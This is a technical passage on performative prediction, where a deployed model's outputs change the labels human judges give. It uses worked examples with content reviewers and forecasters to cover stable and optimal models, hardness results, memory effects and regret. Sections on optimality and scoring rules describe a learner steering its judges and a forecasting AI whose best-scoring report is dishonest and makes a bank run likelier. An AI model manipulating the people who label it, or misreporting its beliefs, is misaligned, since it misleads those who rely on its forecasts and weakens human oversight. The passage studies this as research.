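The coin's labels move towards the model, but labels can also move away from it, and then retraining overshoots. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the example of a travel-time forecast: if it predicts a slow trip, drivers avoid the route and the trip becomes faster. Suppose rain would add 12 minutes if nobody responded to the forecast, and each extra minute in the forecast keeps away enough drivers to save half a minute. A forecast of 6 extra minutes then leads to an actual delay of 9, a forecast of 9 leads to 7.5, and a forecast of 7.5 leads to 8.25. The errors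 alternate in direction but halve each time, so the forecast approaches 8.

A stronger reaction can rule out a stable model. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, θ is a single prediction between 0 and 1, and the loss is its squared difference from the label. The judge labels every case 0 if θ is at least 1/2, and 1 if θ is lower. Retraining therefore moves every prediction below 1/2 to 1 and every other prediction to 0. No prediction is stable, and repeated retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The argument of 1954 depended on continuity, which fails here at 1/2. Although no single fixed prediction can match such a judge on average, Perdomo proves that a learner that may randomise its predictions can.

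A panel of contrarian judges behaves more smoothly. In a constructed example, each judge forbids a case if the model's predicted probability of "forbidden" is below her personal threshold, and thresholds are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. For a prediction θ in that range, the share of judges who forbid the case is 1.5 − 2θ. A prediction of 0.5 is stable because half the judges then forbid the case.

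However, retraining reaches this stable point only if it starts there. From 0.51 it moves to 0.48, then to 0.54, 0.42, 0.66 and 0.18. The distance from 0.5 doubles each time, until the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 as they do with a single contrarian. Here the sensitivity is 2 and γ/β is 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists at any finite sensitivity if the loss is convex and continuous and the model's parameters lie in a closed and bounded range, but this doesn't guarantee that retraining will reach it.

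Engineers could force convergence by adding a penalty that pulls the model towards some default. This increases γ, so the theorem allows greater sensitivity. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that the penalty may eliminate the meaningful stable points. In the panel example, adding 2θ² to the loss pulls θ towards 0. Retraining then divides the judges' average label by 3 and converges from any start to θ = 0.3, where 90 per cent of the judges forbid the case. The penalty has stopped the model from changing, but the judges disagree with it more than they did at 0.5.

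### Why a stable model can be hard to find

Bisection works better than plain retraining when the model has a single parameter. In the panel example, a deployed prediction of 0.4 leads 70 per cent of the judges to forbid the case, so retraining raises the prediction. A prediction of 0.6 leads 30 per cent to forbid it, so retraining lowers the prediction. A stable value must lie between the two, and the learner can close in on it by repeatedly halving the interval. With thousands of parameters, knowing which way retraining moves the model from two points no longer confines the search in this way.

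Anagnostides and colleagues show that this difficulty is fundamental. They combine the three constants into one measure of influence, ρ = εβ/γ, so that Perdomo's theorem covers ρ below 1. They prove that finding an approximately stable model is *PPAD-complete* when ρ is only slightly above 1, even if the loss is a squared distance and the data shift linearly with the parameters. How far above 1 ρ must be depends on the precision required. At a precision of 0.001, their result already covers problems with ρ of about 1.07.

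PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists. The standard picture is an enormous network of points connected by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and one out. A short calculation gives the neighbours of any point, and the searcher knows where one path starts. That path must end somewhere, because the network is finite and the path cannot loop back on itself. But the end may be exponentially many steps away, and nobody knows a method that always finds an end quickly.

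A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and an efficient method for solving it would give efficient methods for every other problem in the class. One PPAD-complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. Researchers have looked for an efficient general method for many years without success. Most doubt that one exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

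Another result in the same paper does not depend on any such belief. It concerns a learner that can try a model and see what retraining on the resulting data would produce, but knows nothing else about how the data depend on the model. For some problems with ρ slightly above 1, any method available to this learner needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. For a company with a reactive judge, each trial would require another deployment and another round of labelling.

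These are worst-case results, and the hard problems in the proofs are artificial. A real judge's reaction might depend on only a few features and be much easier to predict. The researchers also give an efficient method for a narrow zone just above 1, where plain retraining may fail. But the results rule out a general method that efficiently finds a stable model for every strongly reactive judge, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently.

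### A judge who compares cases only with each other

Weak influence makes a stable model easy to find, but that model may be useless. In a constructed example, drafts have harm scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a judge forbids the worst tenth of the drafts she sees. At first she sees everything and forbids scores above 0.9. The learner removes those drafts and retrains. The worst tenth of the remainder lies above 0.81, and after the next round it lies above 0.729. If the filter's cutoff is θ, the judge's is 0.9θ. Retraining therefore converges to a cutoff of 0, which blocks every draft, and after 22 rounds the filter already blocks more than 90 per cent of them.

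The convergence theorem applies to this judge if the learner fits its cutoff to hers by squared error. The sensitivity is then 0.9, which is less than γ/β = 1, so there is a unique stable cutoff and retraining converges to it from any start. This cutoff satisfies θ = 0.9θ, so it is 0. If the judge instead forbade the worst hundredth, the cutoff would still converge to 0, but more slowly, taking 69 rounds to fall below one half.

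The engineers might not notice this from the judge's rejection rate. In every round she forbids a tenth of what the filter lets through, so the filter appears to perform as it did before. They could see the trend by counting how many drafts the filter blocks. A company could create such a judge by accident, for example by telling reviewers to flag the worst tenth of each batch.

People who judge without a quota probably rely only partly on comparing cases. The experiments on prevalence-induced concept change found that judgments shift as the mix of cases changes, but they did not show that people abandon fixed standards altogether. Suppose the judge's cutoff is the average of 0.9θ, which reflects comparison with other cases, and a fixed standard of 0.7. Retraining then settles at about 0.64, fairly close to the fixed standard. If 0.9θ gets nine tenths of the weight instead of half, retraining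 settles at about 0.37.

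## Performative optimality, or when steering the judge lowers the error

A stable model need not be the one that makes the fewest errors in use, because deploying another would change the data. To allow for this, Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of a model θ as

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

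Stability is tested by scoring every model on the same data, which comes from the deployed model, whereas optimality is tested by scoring each model on the data it would produce if deployed. A model's error in the test of optimality therefore includes the effect of the judge's reaction to that model. An optimal model may have low error because it fits her labels well or because it changes them.

For some reactive judges, the stable and optimal models are the same. When the filter is set at 4, the medicines reviewer with the cutoff 2 + θ/2 also has a cutoff of 4, so the two agree on every draft. The filter's risk is then zero, and no filter can do better. The stable and optimal models can differ only if some error remains at the stable point, as in the coin example.

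### The coin's optimum

The coin's label is "forbidden" with probability 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X, and the model predicts 1/2 + θX. Its expected squared error has two parts. One is the randomness of the label, 1/4 − (μ + εθ)², which remains even if the prediction equals the true probability. The other is the squared gap between the predicted and the true probability, (μ + εθ − θ)². Together they give

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

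which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). For μ = ε = 0.2, the two models compare as follows.

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Predicted share forbidden, replies with amounts | 75% | 83.3% |
| Actual share forbidden, replies with amounts | 75% | 76.7% |
| Error from random labels | 0.1875 | 0.1789 |
| Error from wrong probabilities | 0 | 0.0044 |
| Performative risk | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

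The optimal model describes the judge less accurately than the stable one. It overstates how often she forbids replies that mention amounts, and this steers her actual rate from 75 to 76.7 per cent. Her labels become slightly easier to predict, which lowers the error by more than the overstatement raises it.

Ordinary retraining would undo this. On the labels collected under the optimal model, the best fit is θ = 0.267, and switching to it seems to lower the error from 0.1833 to 0.1789. Once the new model is deployed, the judge moves back a little and the error rises to 0.186. Further rounds bring θ to its stable value of 0.25.

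If the judge reacts against the model's predictions, the optimal prediction is milder than the stable one because it provokes her less. With ε = −0.2, the stable value is 0.167 and the optimum is 0.143.

A learner can also gain by making a judge more consistent without moving her average. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example in which the data have a fixed mean but a spread proportional to the prediction θ. Suppose a judge's severity scores average 6 whatever the model predicts, with a standard deviation of θ/2. The stable prediction is 6, the true average. The optimal prediction is 4.8, which is below the average but reduces the scatter enough to lower the expected squared error from 9 to 7.2.

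### When a stable model is close to optimal

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model lie near each other when influence is weak. Let L_z bound how much the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. With the sensitivity ε and the strong convexity constant γ from the convergence theorem, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most

2L_zε/γ.

To derive the bound, let d be the distance between the optimal model and the stable model. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher than the stable model's by at least γd²/2, because the loss is strongly convex. Deploying the optimal model moves the data by at most εd, which can lower its loss by at most L_zεd. This reduction must at least offset the increase for the model to be optimal, so γd²/2 ≤ L_zεd, and dividing by γd/2 gives d ≤ 2L_zε/γ. For the coin, with θ between 0 and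 0.5, the bound is 0.2 and the actual distance is about 0.083.

The guarantee is only useful if L_z is small enough. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. Every data point equals εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. Since z = εθ after deployment, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

Retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ in each round, so θ converges to 0 whenever ε is below γ/β. But if ε is above γ/(2β), the coefficient of θ² is negative, and θ = 0 is the worst model.

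With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −1 and 1, the risk is −0.25θ². (A loss can be negative here, since only differences matter.) If retraining starts at θ = 1, where the risk is −0.25, θ moves to 0.75, where the risk is about −0.14, and then to about 0.56, where it is about −0.08. The risk rises at each step, yet each new model looks better than the last on the data available when the engineers choose it. On the data from θ = 1, for example, switching to 0.75 appears to lower the loss from −0.25 to −0.28.

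One can read z as how strongly a judge leans towards forbidding or allowing, and the loss as rewarding agreement with a judge who leans strongly. This judge has no leaning of her own and takes on three quarters of the model's. Each retraining fits the model to her weaker leaning, so both leanings shrink towards zero. The optimal models are the extremes, −1 and 1, which keep her leaning strong. Whether anyone should want her to lean strongly is debatable, but retraining leads to the worst possible result by the stated measure.

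The closeness theorem still holds in this example, but its bound is 1.5, more than the distance from 0 to either end of the allowed range. Miller and colleagues also show that γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, is a more general threshold. Below it, the performative risk is bowl-shaped, so a search that keeps moving downhill will reach the optimum, provided the data meet a further condition. For any fixed model, the loss on the data produced by deploying an average of two models must be no higher than the same average of its losses on the data each of the two produces. A yes-or-no label whose probability changes linearly with θ, like the coin's, satisfies this condition.

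### Predictions that look right on outcomes they shaped

Perdomo's randomising learner can match even a contrarian judge on average. It works whenever the label depends only on the case and the prediction for that case. The reaction to the prediction can be abrupt, as when school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted score falls below a threshold.

His method keeps a running tally of past errors, giving more weight to those from cases and predictions similar to the current one. If similar predictions have been too low, it predicts a higher value, and if they have been too high, a lower one. Where it can, it picks the value at which the weighted errors cancel. The final predictor applies a rule drawn at random from the earlier rounds. Its remaining mismatch roughly halves each time the number of labels quadruples.

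With a yes-or-no label and squared error, Perdomo proves that such a predictor is also performatively stable. This is compatible with the result of Anagnostides and colleagues that stable models can be hard to find, because his predictor may randomise and need not belong to the class of models it is compared with, and the cases themselves do not react. Perdomo's result doesn't cover the medicines reviewer, whose label for one draft depends on what the filter does to all the others.

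Perdomo gives an example of a predictor that is well calibrated but bad, in which the outcome nearly copies the forecast. Suppose the outcome is a judge's label, and the learner predicts the probability that she forbids a case. She forbids it with the predicted probability plus one percentage point if the prediction is at most 50 per cent, and minus one point if it is higher. A predictor that alternates at random between 50 per cent and a value just above it matches her labels on average and passes every test based on a continuous function of the prediction. Its squared error is about 0.25, no better than assigning even odds to a coin toss, and no fixed prediction does noticeably worse. If the learner instead predicts "allowed" with certainty, she forbids only 1 per cent of cases, and the error is 0.01.

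Predicting "forbidden" with certainty also gives an error of 0.01, so this judge has two optimal models, one that leads her to allow almost everything and one that leads her to forbid almost everything. Performative risk can't be used to choose between them. For the judge who forbids the worst tenth of what she sees, the optimal filter still blocks every draft if the loss is the squared difference between her cutoff of 0.9θ and the filter's cutoff of θ.

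Miller and colleagues suggest adding a term to the loss for the model's effect on the data. A lender might want a model that predicts defaults accurately and also keeps the average default rate low. For the judge of the worst tenth, one could add the squared distance between her cutoff and a target of 0.7, which someone has to choose. The optimal filter then has a cutoff of about 0.77, and hers is about 0.69. Retraining still ends at 0, because the added term depends only on her labels, which are the same for every model the engineers compare in a given round. The extra term has an effect only if the learner anticipates her reaction.

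### Forecasters paid for accuracy

A learner that anticipates its effect on the judge has an incentive to misreport what it expects. Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters earn the highest expected score by reporting their beliefs honestly. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The loss used to train large language models is based on one such rule, the logarithmic rule.

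Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop that assumption. They call a report p a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, where f(p) is what the forecaster believes about the outcome once she has reported p. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

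f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all fixed points. Suppose the forecaster wants the lowest expected squared error. At 10 or 90 per cent, the error is 0.09. If she announces that a run is certain, its probability becomes 94.6 per cent and her error falls to 0.054, the lowest available. Her best report is therefore inaccurate, and it also makes the run far more likely than an honest forecast of 10 per cent would.

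The example has strong feedback, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem also arises when feedback is weak. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with weak feedback and a single fixed point in which another report scores better than the fixed point. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at the edge, where some outcome has probability zero.

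They also show that the best report differs from the resulting probabilities by at most L_fL_G/γ. Here L_f limits how fast the outcome responds to the report, and L_G and γ are the maximum slope and minimum curvature of G, where G(q) is the expected score of an honest report when the true probabilities are q. In simulations with a squared-error rule, errors above 5 to 10 per cent were common, though the setting was artificial.

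For a yes-or-no outcome with limited influence, a scoring rule can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as desired. Exact honesty is harder to achieve, as *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows in a related model where the forecaster is also penalized if someone discovers a misreport. For true probabilities other than 0, one half and 1, an honest report is not even a local optimum in that model, however large the penalty. With more than two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that even the approximate solution is impossible in general. A judge who chooses between "forbidden" and "allowed" is thus an easier case than one who can also choose "allowed with a warning".

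Changing how the learner trains may be simpler than changing its score. Oesterheld and colleagues find that repeated retraining and prediction markets, among other procedures, end at or near fixed points. A learner that only refits its model to the latest labels can still influence the judge, but it does not calculate how to change her next labels, and it gets no reward for choosing the influence that makes her easiest to predict.

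### How far a learner can move people

The possible gain from steering depends on how much people respond. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure this for a firm and the people who use its service. Let z(u) be person u's current data and z_f(u) the data she would produce if the firm took action f, such as deploying another model. The firm's *performative power* is

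P = sup over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

which is the largest average change that any available action could cause.

Suppose a panel of judges responds like the coin. The current model has θ = 0.25, the firm may choose any θ from 0 to 0.5, and no judge switches back as θ rises. Moving θ to either limit would change 5 per cent of the labels, so P = 0.05. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm that fits a model to its existing data comes within 4L_zP of the lowest possible performative risk. Here that bound is 0.2, while the gain from steering is about 0.004. The theorem is more informative when power is close to zero, because it then shows that steering can lower the risk only slightly.

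Competition reduces power. In one model of competition, people choose freely between two firms with equivalent services, and at equilibrium neither firm has any power. In another, many firms share influence over the same population, and each takes its own effect into account. As the number of firms grows, they approach a predictive model that would be stable for a single firm. If they collude, they choose the predictive model that would be optimal for a single firm.

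In the coin example, if C firms share the influence on a judge equally and each minimises its own error, they all settle at θ = μ/(1 − ε − ε/C). For μ = ε = 0.2, this is 0.333 for one firm, 0.286 for two and 0.256 for ten, approaching the stable value of 0.25 as C grows. A reviewer who reads one company's chatbot all day is closer to the one-firm case than someone who uses several. Personalisation has the opposite effect to adding firms, since in their model of people who adapt to a classifier, a firm has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person.

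An investigator can use the measure without knowing how people respond or what the firm is trying to achieve. The measured effect of any single change to the model gives a lower bound on P. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the measure can be used in advance to judge whether a platform could plausibly cause a particular change, and afterwards to quantify the effect of something the platform did.

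### Why the search needs trials on the judge

Labels from a single deployment can't determine the optimum, however many there are, because they don't show the model's influence on the judge. For example, at θ = 0.25, the judge's rate of 75 per cent for replies with amounts fits μ = ε = 0.2, which puts the optimum at 0.333. The same rate fits equally well a judge who ignores the model, with μ = 0.25 and ε = 0, which puts the optimum at 0.25.

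Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method for influence that shifts the data linearly. The learner first deploys a series of randomly chosen models and estimates the shift from the results. It then uses the estimate to calculate the best model without further deployments. For the coin, two trials with many labels each would be enough. At θ = 0 the judge forbids 70 per cent of replies with amounts, and at θ = 0.5 she forbids 80 per cent, which gives μ = ε = 0.2 and the optimum of 0.333.

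In their simulation of loan applicants, this method needed a few thousand data points when influence was weak, while a general search that made no specific assumption about how applicants respond had not fully converged after a million. The advantage depends on whether people respond roughly as assumed.

Du, Xie and Dong (2026), in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, avoid this assumption. Their method separates the effect of a model change into two parts. The learner knows the loss function, so it can calculate how a new model would score on the current data. To estimate how the data would change in response, it deploys slightly altered models, changing one parameter at a time. It combines both parts into a local estimate of the performative risk and proposes a step within the region where it currently trusts the estimate. If deploying the proposed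 model lowers the risk roughly as predicted, the learner keeps it and may allow a longer next step. Otherwise it returns to the previous model and tries a shorter step.

In their experiments, methods with a correct model of the response could work with less data, but the new method kept working when such a model fitted poorly. Each step of the new method needs data from d + 2 deployments, where d is the number of parameters. That is 12 deployments for a filter with ten settings and more than a billion for a language model with a billion parameters, so engineers could use the method to tune only a few settings. The theory also guarantees only that the method reaches a point where the performative risk is nearly flat. The worst model in Miller's counterexample is such a point, though a method that looks for lower risk would be unlikely to end there unless it started close by.

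These trials themselves influence the judge. The company has to deploy a permissive filter to learn how the medicines reviewer reacts to it, and users may then receive dangerous replies. If the reviewer remembers earlier trials, their order also affects the estimates.

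## Judges with memory and stability over a whole history

The distribution map D assigns one distribution of cases and labels to each model. A judge with a memory does not fit this map, because she may label the same cases differently in two different weeks even if the same filter is in service in both. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, D describes people who have finished adapting to a model, so it can't represent how far people have adapted at a given time.

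Suppose the medicines reviewer now needs time to adapt. Her cutoff used to jump to 2 + θ/2 as soon as a filter with cutoff θ was deployed, but now it moves half of the remaining distance to that value each week. If she starts at 7 and the engineers set the filter to 7, her cutoff is 6.25 after one week and 5.875 after two, and it keeps approaching 5.5. The engineers need to know her current cutoff as well as the filter's to predict her next labels.

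Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, add this information. Their *transition map* Tr takes the previous distribution and the newly deployed model to the next distribution:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

The counterpart of a stable model is a *stable pair*, a distribution d* and a model θ* such that d* = Tr(d*; θ*) and no model has a lower expected loss on d* than θ*. At a stable pair, the judge has stopped adapting, and retraining returns the model already in use. For the slow reviewer, this happens when her cutoff and the filter's are both 4, as before.

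This map depends on the past only through the current data. Two reviewers who label identically this week must therefore react identically to next week's model, even if only one has spent years reading blunt chatbot replies.

### When retraining still converges

Brown and colleagues limit the judge's reaction with a single constant, called κ here. If the previous distribution and the deployed model both change, the next distribution may move by at most κ times the sum of the two changes. When κ is below 1, keeping one model in service makes the data settle on a long-run distribution that depends only on that model. Retraining every round converges to a unique stable pair if

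κ(1 + β/γ) < 1,

where β and γ are the smoothness and strong convexity constants of the loss. If β and γ are equal, κ must be below 1/2, whereas the theorem for judges without memory allows a sensitivity of up to 1.

The limit is stricter because influence accumulates. A change in the model moves the data by κ in the first round, and the memory of that movement adds κ² in the next, then κ³, and so on. The total is κ/(1 − κ). The condition above is the same as requiring this total to be below γ/β, which is the old condition applied to the judge's long-run reaction.

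An example from the same paper shows that the limit cannot be relaxed in general. It can be read as a judge whose severity score for a case is 1 + κ × (her last score) + κ × (the model's prediction). With squared error, retraining sets the prediction to her last score. At κ = 0.4, a score of 10 is followed by 9, 8.2 and 7.56, and the scores approach 5. At κ = 0.6, a score of 5 is followed by 7, 9.4 and 12.28, and the scores grow without bound. Without the memory term, retraining would converge to a score of 2.5 even at κ = 0.6.

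### Memory that fades

Memory does not always add to the model's influence. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, the new distribution is a weighted average of the old one and the judge's full response to the current model:

dₜ = (1 − δ)dₜ₋₁ + δD(θₜ).

This is called *geometric decay* because the weight on each past model shrinks by the same factor every round. The table applies it to the coin from earlier sections, with μ = ε = 0.2, where a judge who has seen no model forbids 70 per cent of replies that mention amounts. It compares a judge who responds fully each round (δ = 1) with one who gives half the weight to her previous labels (δ = 1/2). In both cases, engineers retrain on the latest labels every round.

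| Round | θ, no memory | Share forbidden | θ, δ = 1/2 | Share forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 74% | 0.2 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 74.8% | 0.22 | 73.2% |
| 3 | 0.248 | 74.96% | 0.232 | 73.9% |
| 4 | 0.2496 | 74.99% | 0.239 | 74.4% |

Both judges approach 75 per cent, because the long-run response to any model is still D(θ). Memory only slows the approach, so the distance to the stable point shrinks to 60 per cent of its previous value each round instead of 20 per cent. The convergence theorem does not quite cover this case, because its one constant must bound the effect of memory as well as the effect of the model. This makes κ equal to 1/2 here, which is exactly at the theorem's limit.

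Fading memory can even make an unstable retraining process converge. Without memory, the panel of contrarian judges drove retraining away from its stable point of 0.5. If the panel gives half the weight to its previous labels, a prediction of 0.6 is followed by 0.45, 0.525 and 0.4875. The judges still react against the model's predictions, but their labels change slowly enough for retraining to settle at 0.5.

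Short trials also give misleading estimates when the judge has memory. Suppose engineers estimate the coin judge's reaction by switching from θ = 0 to θ = 0.5 for one round. Her rate rises from 70 to 75 per cent, although it would reach 80 if they kept θ at 0.5. They would conclude that her sensitivity is 0.1 and place the optimal model at θ = 0.25, when the long-run optimum is 0.333.

### Waiting before retraining

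Engineers could wait to retrain each model until the judge has nearly settled. Brown and colleagues call this delayed retraining and prove that it also converges, under a somewhat stricter condition on κ. It needs fewer new models but more time. Over eight weeks with the coin judge at δ = 1/2, retraining every week takes eight models and brings her rate to 74.92 per cent, while retraining every four weeks takes two models and brings it to 74.69 per cent.

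Brown and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated three groups of loan applicants who learned of each new model immediately, one round late or two rounds late. When the model's influence on applicants was weak or moderate, waiting three rounds between updates required fewer retrainings, but retraining every round settled sooner at every strength they tried. As in the earlier bank simulation, the applicants' features changed but their labels did not.

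Brown and colleagues define the optimal model for a judge with memory as the one that performs best on the long-run distribution it would produce if it stayed in service forever. The distance between stable and optimal models is then at most 2L_zκ/(γ(1 − κ)), which is the earlier bound with the long-run influence κ/(1 − κ) in place of the sensitivity. The definition leaves out errors made while the judge adapts, which may matter more than long-run errors if she takes years to settle.

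### Judges who also change for outside reasons

In the work of Brown and colleagues, every change in the data follows from the models deployed and a fixed rule. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add changes that the learner does not cause. In round t, the data come from

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ,

where Pₜ is a distribution that the model does not affect and αₜ is its share of the data. One can think of two groups of reviewers, one that reads the chatbot's replies every day and one that follows only public medical guidance. Lee and Zrnic's model has no memory, since only the current θ affects the labels, but the outside part may change from round to round.

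Retraining is more stable when a share α of the labels comes from an outside source that does not react. The contraction factor falls from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ, because only the remaining share 1 − α reacts. If half of the reviewers never see the chatbot, the others can react twice as strongly and retraining will be just as stable.

When the outside part of the labels changes over time, the stable point moves. In a constructed example, half of the labels come from the coin judge with μ = ε = 0.2. The other half come from reviewers who forbid 60 per cent of replies with amounts in odd weeks and 80 per cent in even weeks, and who treat other replies in the mirror-image way. The stable θ is 0.167 in odd weeks and 0.278 in even weeks. Retraining always uses last week's labels, so it eventually deploys 0.268 in odd weeks and 0.177 in even weeks. The deployed θ is off by about 0.1 every week, even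 though the reaction to the model is weak.

Lee and Zrnic measure such delays by adding up, over all rounds, the difference between the learner's performative risk and that of the current stable model. For retraining, they prove that the total is at most a constant times the initial distance from stability plus the *path length*, the total distance that the stable point travels. Slow drift therefore adds little to the total, while fast drift can add a lot in every round. In their simulation with credit data, a larger outside share lowered the total when the outside part was fixed and raised it when the outside part changed at random each round.

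A stable model may have a higher risk than its neighbours, so a learner can get a negative total. With the coin judge alone, this would happen to a learner that stayed at the optimal θ of 0.333. A low total therefore means that the learner made few errors compared with the stable models, but the learner may have achieved this by steering the judge.

### Stable mixtures of models

All of these convergence results need the judge's reaction to be smooth and limited in strength. Farina and Perdomo remove both requirements by letting the learner randomise over several models. A *mixture* μ is a probability distribution over models, from which the learner draws one model for each deployment. It is stable if

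E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ min over θ′ of E[ℓ(z; θ′)],

where on both sides θ is drawn from μ and z is then drawn from D(θ). On the data that the mixture produces, no single model would have a lower average loss. If μ always picks the same model, this is ordinary performative stability.

Their main theorem shows how to build such mixtures from the models that a low-regret algorithm produces. A learner's *regret* after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model on the same data. Many algorithms guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T, whatever data arrive, so regret per round tends to zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a deterministic algorithm with this guarantee produces the models θ₁, …, θ_T and the loss is bounded, then a uniform mixture of these models is stable on average up to an error of Regret_T/T.

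The proof takes any fixed competitor θ* and looks at the learner's expected disadvantage against it in round t, averaged over the labels that the judge might give. In practice the learner sees only one case with its label, zₜ, and so a realised disadvantage of ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; θ*). The average expected disadvantage is equal to

(average of expected minus realised disadvantage) + (average realised disadvantage).

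The part on the right is at most Regret_T/T, by the definition of regret. The part on the left comes only from chance in the judge's labels. Earlier data fix θₜ before the judge draws her label, so the chance term in round t has an expected value of zero whatever happened before. A running total of such terms is a *martingale*, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Its expected value is zero, so the average expected disadvantage is at most the average regret.

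This argument requires no assumption about how the judge reacts. Her reaction may be arbitrarily strong, and she may jump from one rule to another when θ passes a threshold. With an extra smoothness condition on the loss, Farina and Perdomo also show that the mixture from a single run is nearly stable with high probability, up to a further error that shrinks roughly like 1/√T.

Retraining has low enough regret for the theorem if each new model is fitted to all the labels so far and the loss is strongly convex. For a single prediction between 0 and 1 with squared error, the bound on instability is (1 + ln T)/T, or about 0.008 after 1,000 labels. Retraining on the latest labels alone has no such guarantee. The single contrarian judge answers 0 to any prediction of at least 1/2 and 1 to any lower one, so a learner that starts at 0 and then repeats her latest answer has a squared error of 1 every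 time. A learner that predicts the average of all her past answers starts with 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and approaches 1/2, where its squared error is about 0.25.

A mixture of these predictions is stable because they differ slightly and produce both answers almost equally often. Farina and Perdomo note that the mixture is also close to optimal in this example. It still describes her standard poorly, because the current prediction determines her answer, while the mixture gives each answer a probability of about one half.

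In other problems, a stable mixture may contain models that differ a lot. Two users with the same question could then be treated differently because the company drew different models for them. This may be hard to defend if the models enforce a rule about what is forbidden.

The number of deployments is also a practical obstacle. In a later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) observe that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method finds a stable mixture with roughly d log(1/a) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and a is the permitted instability. For a filter with ten settings and a = 0.001, that is about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. A standard online algorithm could take on the order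 of a million if the loss is convex but not strongly convex. They also prove that no method can do much better at high accuracy.

The same paper shows that if the loss is well behaved and influence is weak (εβ/γ at most 1), averaging the parameters of the models in a stable mixture gives a single stable model. The mixture must meet a slightly stricter definition of stability, and the paper's method finds mixtures that do. These results assume a judge without memory.

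### Stability of a whole sequence

Memory makes the idea of a mixture less useful. The labels that a judge gave in round 50 depended on the 49 rounds before, so drawing the same model again in round 500 may bring different labels. For this case, Farina and Perdomo define stability for the sequence of models that the learner actually deployed. Let Dₜ be the distribution in round t, which may depend in any way on θ₁, …, θₜ. The models form a *performatively stable sequence* if

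(1/T) Σ E[ℓ(z; θₜ)] ≤ min over θ of (1/T) Σ E[ℓ(z; θ)] + o(1),

where z is drawn from Dₜ in round t and o(1) stands for a term that goes to zero as T grows. Looking back over a long run, no fixed model would have done noticeably better on the labels that the judge gave. Low regret guarantees this too, by the same two-part proof. The luck in each round still averages out, because the history has already fixed both the model and the distribution when the judge draws her label. That reasoning would also cover a judge who reacts to her own earlier labels, as in the history Hₜ from the beginning.

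A performatively stable sequence need not converge to a single model. In a constructed example, a judge forbids everything for 10 cases, allows everything for the next 100, forbids everything for the next 1,000, and so on. A learner that predicts the share of cases forbidden so far has low regret, so its predictions form a stable sequence, but they keep swinging between about 9 and 91 per cent. The definition allows this because it concerns only the average loss.

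### What the learner could have had

More seriously, the comparison in the definition evaluates the fixed model on the labels that the judge produced in response to the learner, although she might have labelled differently if that model had been in use. Brown and colleagues remark that regret has no clear interpretation when the other side can adapt to the learner.

A constructed judge looks only at the first prediction. If it exceeds 0.5, she answers every case by a fair coin toss. Otherwise she always answers 0. A learner starts at 0.6 and then predicts the average of her past answers, with squared error as its loss. After 1,000 cases its expected total loss is about 251.9. The best fixed prediction for the same coin tosses, chosen with hindsight, has an expected loss of about 249.8. The regret is about 2. Per case it is 0.002 and keeps falling, so the sequence is performatively stable.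 A learner that had always predicted 0 would have lost nothing. Starting at 0.6 therefore adds about 1/4 to the loss per case, which regret does not include.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines *policy regret*, which accounts for how the judge would have reacted to a different model. It is the learner's total loss minus the loss that the best fixed model would have had if the learner had used it from the start, with the judge reacting to that model instead. In the example, policy regret is about 251.9. The paper also points out that a learner can game ordinary regret by repeating an action that always makes the opponent assign the maximum loss to every option, because every alternative then looks equally bad.

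Policy regret is much harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that for every learner there is an opponent with unlimited memory against whom the learner's policy regret grows in proportion to T. Their opponent resembles the coin-tossing judge. If the learner takes one particular action first, it incurs a loss of 1 in every later round. Ordinary regret is then zero, since all actions do equally badly after the first round.

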